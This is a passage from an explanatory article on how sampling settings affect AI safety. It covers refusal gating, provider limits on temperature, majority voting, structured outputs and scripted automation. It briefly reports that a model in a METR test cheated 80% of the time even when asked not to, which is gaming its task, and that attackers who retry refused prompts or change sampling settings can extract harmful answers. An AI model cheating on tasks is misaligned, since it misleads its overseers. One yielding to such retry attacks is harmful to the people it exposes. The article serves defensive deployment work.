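The benefit is clearer when an attacker can retry. With ordinary sampling, 14.5–38.2% of refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer in ten tries. Gating reduced this to 1.5–11.9%, so a persistent attacker would still succeed fairly often against some models.

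The remaining failures come mostly from refusals with unusual wording. About 20% of refusals from Qwen2.5, an older model, used wording that wasn't on the list, so the software sampled new answers. About 20% of those new answers were not refusals, which accounts for nearly all of the model's 4.3% failure rate.

Other methods screen the prompt itself, either with a separate classifier or by reading the model's internal activity. Two of these preserved a similar share of refusals, but they also switched many harmless prompts to greedy decoding. In the worst case, on one benchmark, this happened to 77% of the prompts the model would have answered. Refusal gating left at least 98.1% of such prompts on ordinary sampling.

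Howard and colleagues also took prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at T = 2. Between 0.72% and 1.40% of the sampled answers were harmful, which they consider a low risk. At 1.40%, however, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 50 independent answers is harmful. The risk is probably lower in ordinary use, since many of these prompts came from a benchmark built to trick models. But the test stopped every answer at 128 tokens, so it could not detect harm later in a long answer.

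The method's main limit is that it preserves the greedy decision even when that decision is wrong. If a model's greedy decision is to comply with a dangerous request, it will still comply under gating. If its greedy decision is to refuse a harmless question about how to kill a computer process, the user will get that refusal on every attempt, whereas ordinary sampling might eventually have given an answer.

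With gating, a small difference in probability can greatly change how often the model refuses. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses. If the refusing token has a probability of 51%, gating makes the refusal certain. If it has 49%, the greedy answer complies, so the model samples as usual and complies about half the time. When the probabilities are this close, rounding could change the greedy decision from one run to the next.

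### What providers allow

An operator who runs an open model can choose any of these settings. Companies that rent a leading model increasingly can't.

When Google released Gemini 3, it strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning, because Google optimised the model's reasoning for the default. The mode policy in the Atari game Breakout may have looped in a similar way.

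Google went further in July 2026 and began ignoring any custom temperature, top-p or top-k on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (top-k limits how many tokens the sampler keeps). Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. The change applies to all later Gemini releases, and Google plans to return an error in future generations when a request includes these settings. The Gemini 4 models, which came out in October and November 2026, should therefore either ignore a custom temperature or reject it.

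Silently ignoring a setting is riskier than rejecting it. Since 8 October, Google has redirected requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had set the older model's temperature to zero could now be running at 1.0 without an error message. Any safety tests it ran at zero would then no longer apply to its system.

Anthropic's recent models have similar limits. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Amazon's cloud customers must set that model's temperature to 1.0 and its top-p to 0.99 or leave them unset, and they can't use top-k. LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many providers' models, documents an error for any other temperature or top-p. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Fable 5.1's interface as matching Fable 5's, so Fable 5 probably has the same restriction.

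For example, researchers in the computer-use study had to run OpenAI's GPT-5 at a temperature of 1 because the interface required it. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so deployers should check the current rules for the model they use.

Sending a request with the temperature set to zero is a quick first check of whether the setting works. An error means the provider doesn't allow that value, but a model can also accept the value and ignore it, as Gemini 3.6 Flash does. A better test is to send the same open-ended prompt 20 times at zero and 20 times at the default temperature. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the setting probably has no effect.

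Fixed sampling settings do have some advantages for safety. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing these settings was enough to make aligned models give many more harmful answers, and users can't change them if the provider fixes them. The provider's safety tests are also more likely to have used the same temperature as the deployed system.

### Options without a temperature setting

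A deployer can get much of the effect of a lower temperature by asking for several answers and taking the most common one. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks the harmful one 10% of the time. The majority of five independent answers is harmful 0.9% of the time, close to the 1.2% that a temperature of 0.5 would give.

Voting has the same weakness. If the model picks the harmful option 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is harmful 68% of the time. Each decision takes five times as much compute, and the system must collect all five answers before acting. One advantage over a lower temperature is that voting compares complete decisions instead of sharpening each token's distribution separately.

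For more deterministic behaviour, Google recommends putting explicit rules in the system instruction, the text a model receives before each conversation. The computer-use results suggest that this can help when the task is ambiguous. But an instruction changes the probabilities of a model's actions without limiting them. In the METR test described earlier, the rate of cheating was still 80% when the model was asked not to cheat.

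Masking gives a firmer limit. Many providers offer a form of it called structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format and can restrict a field to a list of permitted values. For the old file, the list could contain only "archive", "copy" and "move". The deployer should also remove the agent's permission to delete files, because the list covers only this one field.

For a repeated task, the model can write an ordinary program once. Engineers then test the program and run it without the model, so daily use involves no sampling. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that such programs can be very reliable under fixed conditions but may fail catastrophically when the environment changes. For example, a program that clicks a button at a fixed position will click on something else after a redesign. The program should check that the screen looks as expected and stop if it doesn't.

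If none of this is enough, the deployer can switch to an open model on its own servers, where it can set the temperature and truncation, use batch-invariant inference and add refusal gating. The deployer has reason to test the new settings on the actual task first, since temperature zero made Qwen less reliable on OSWorld.
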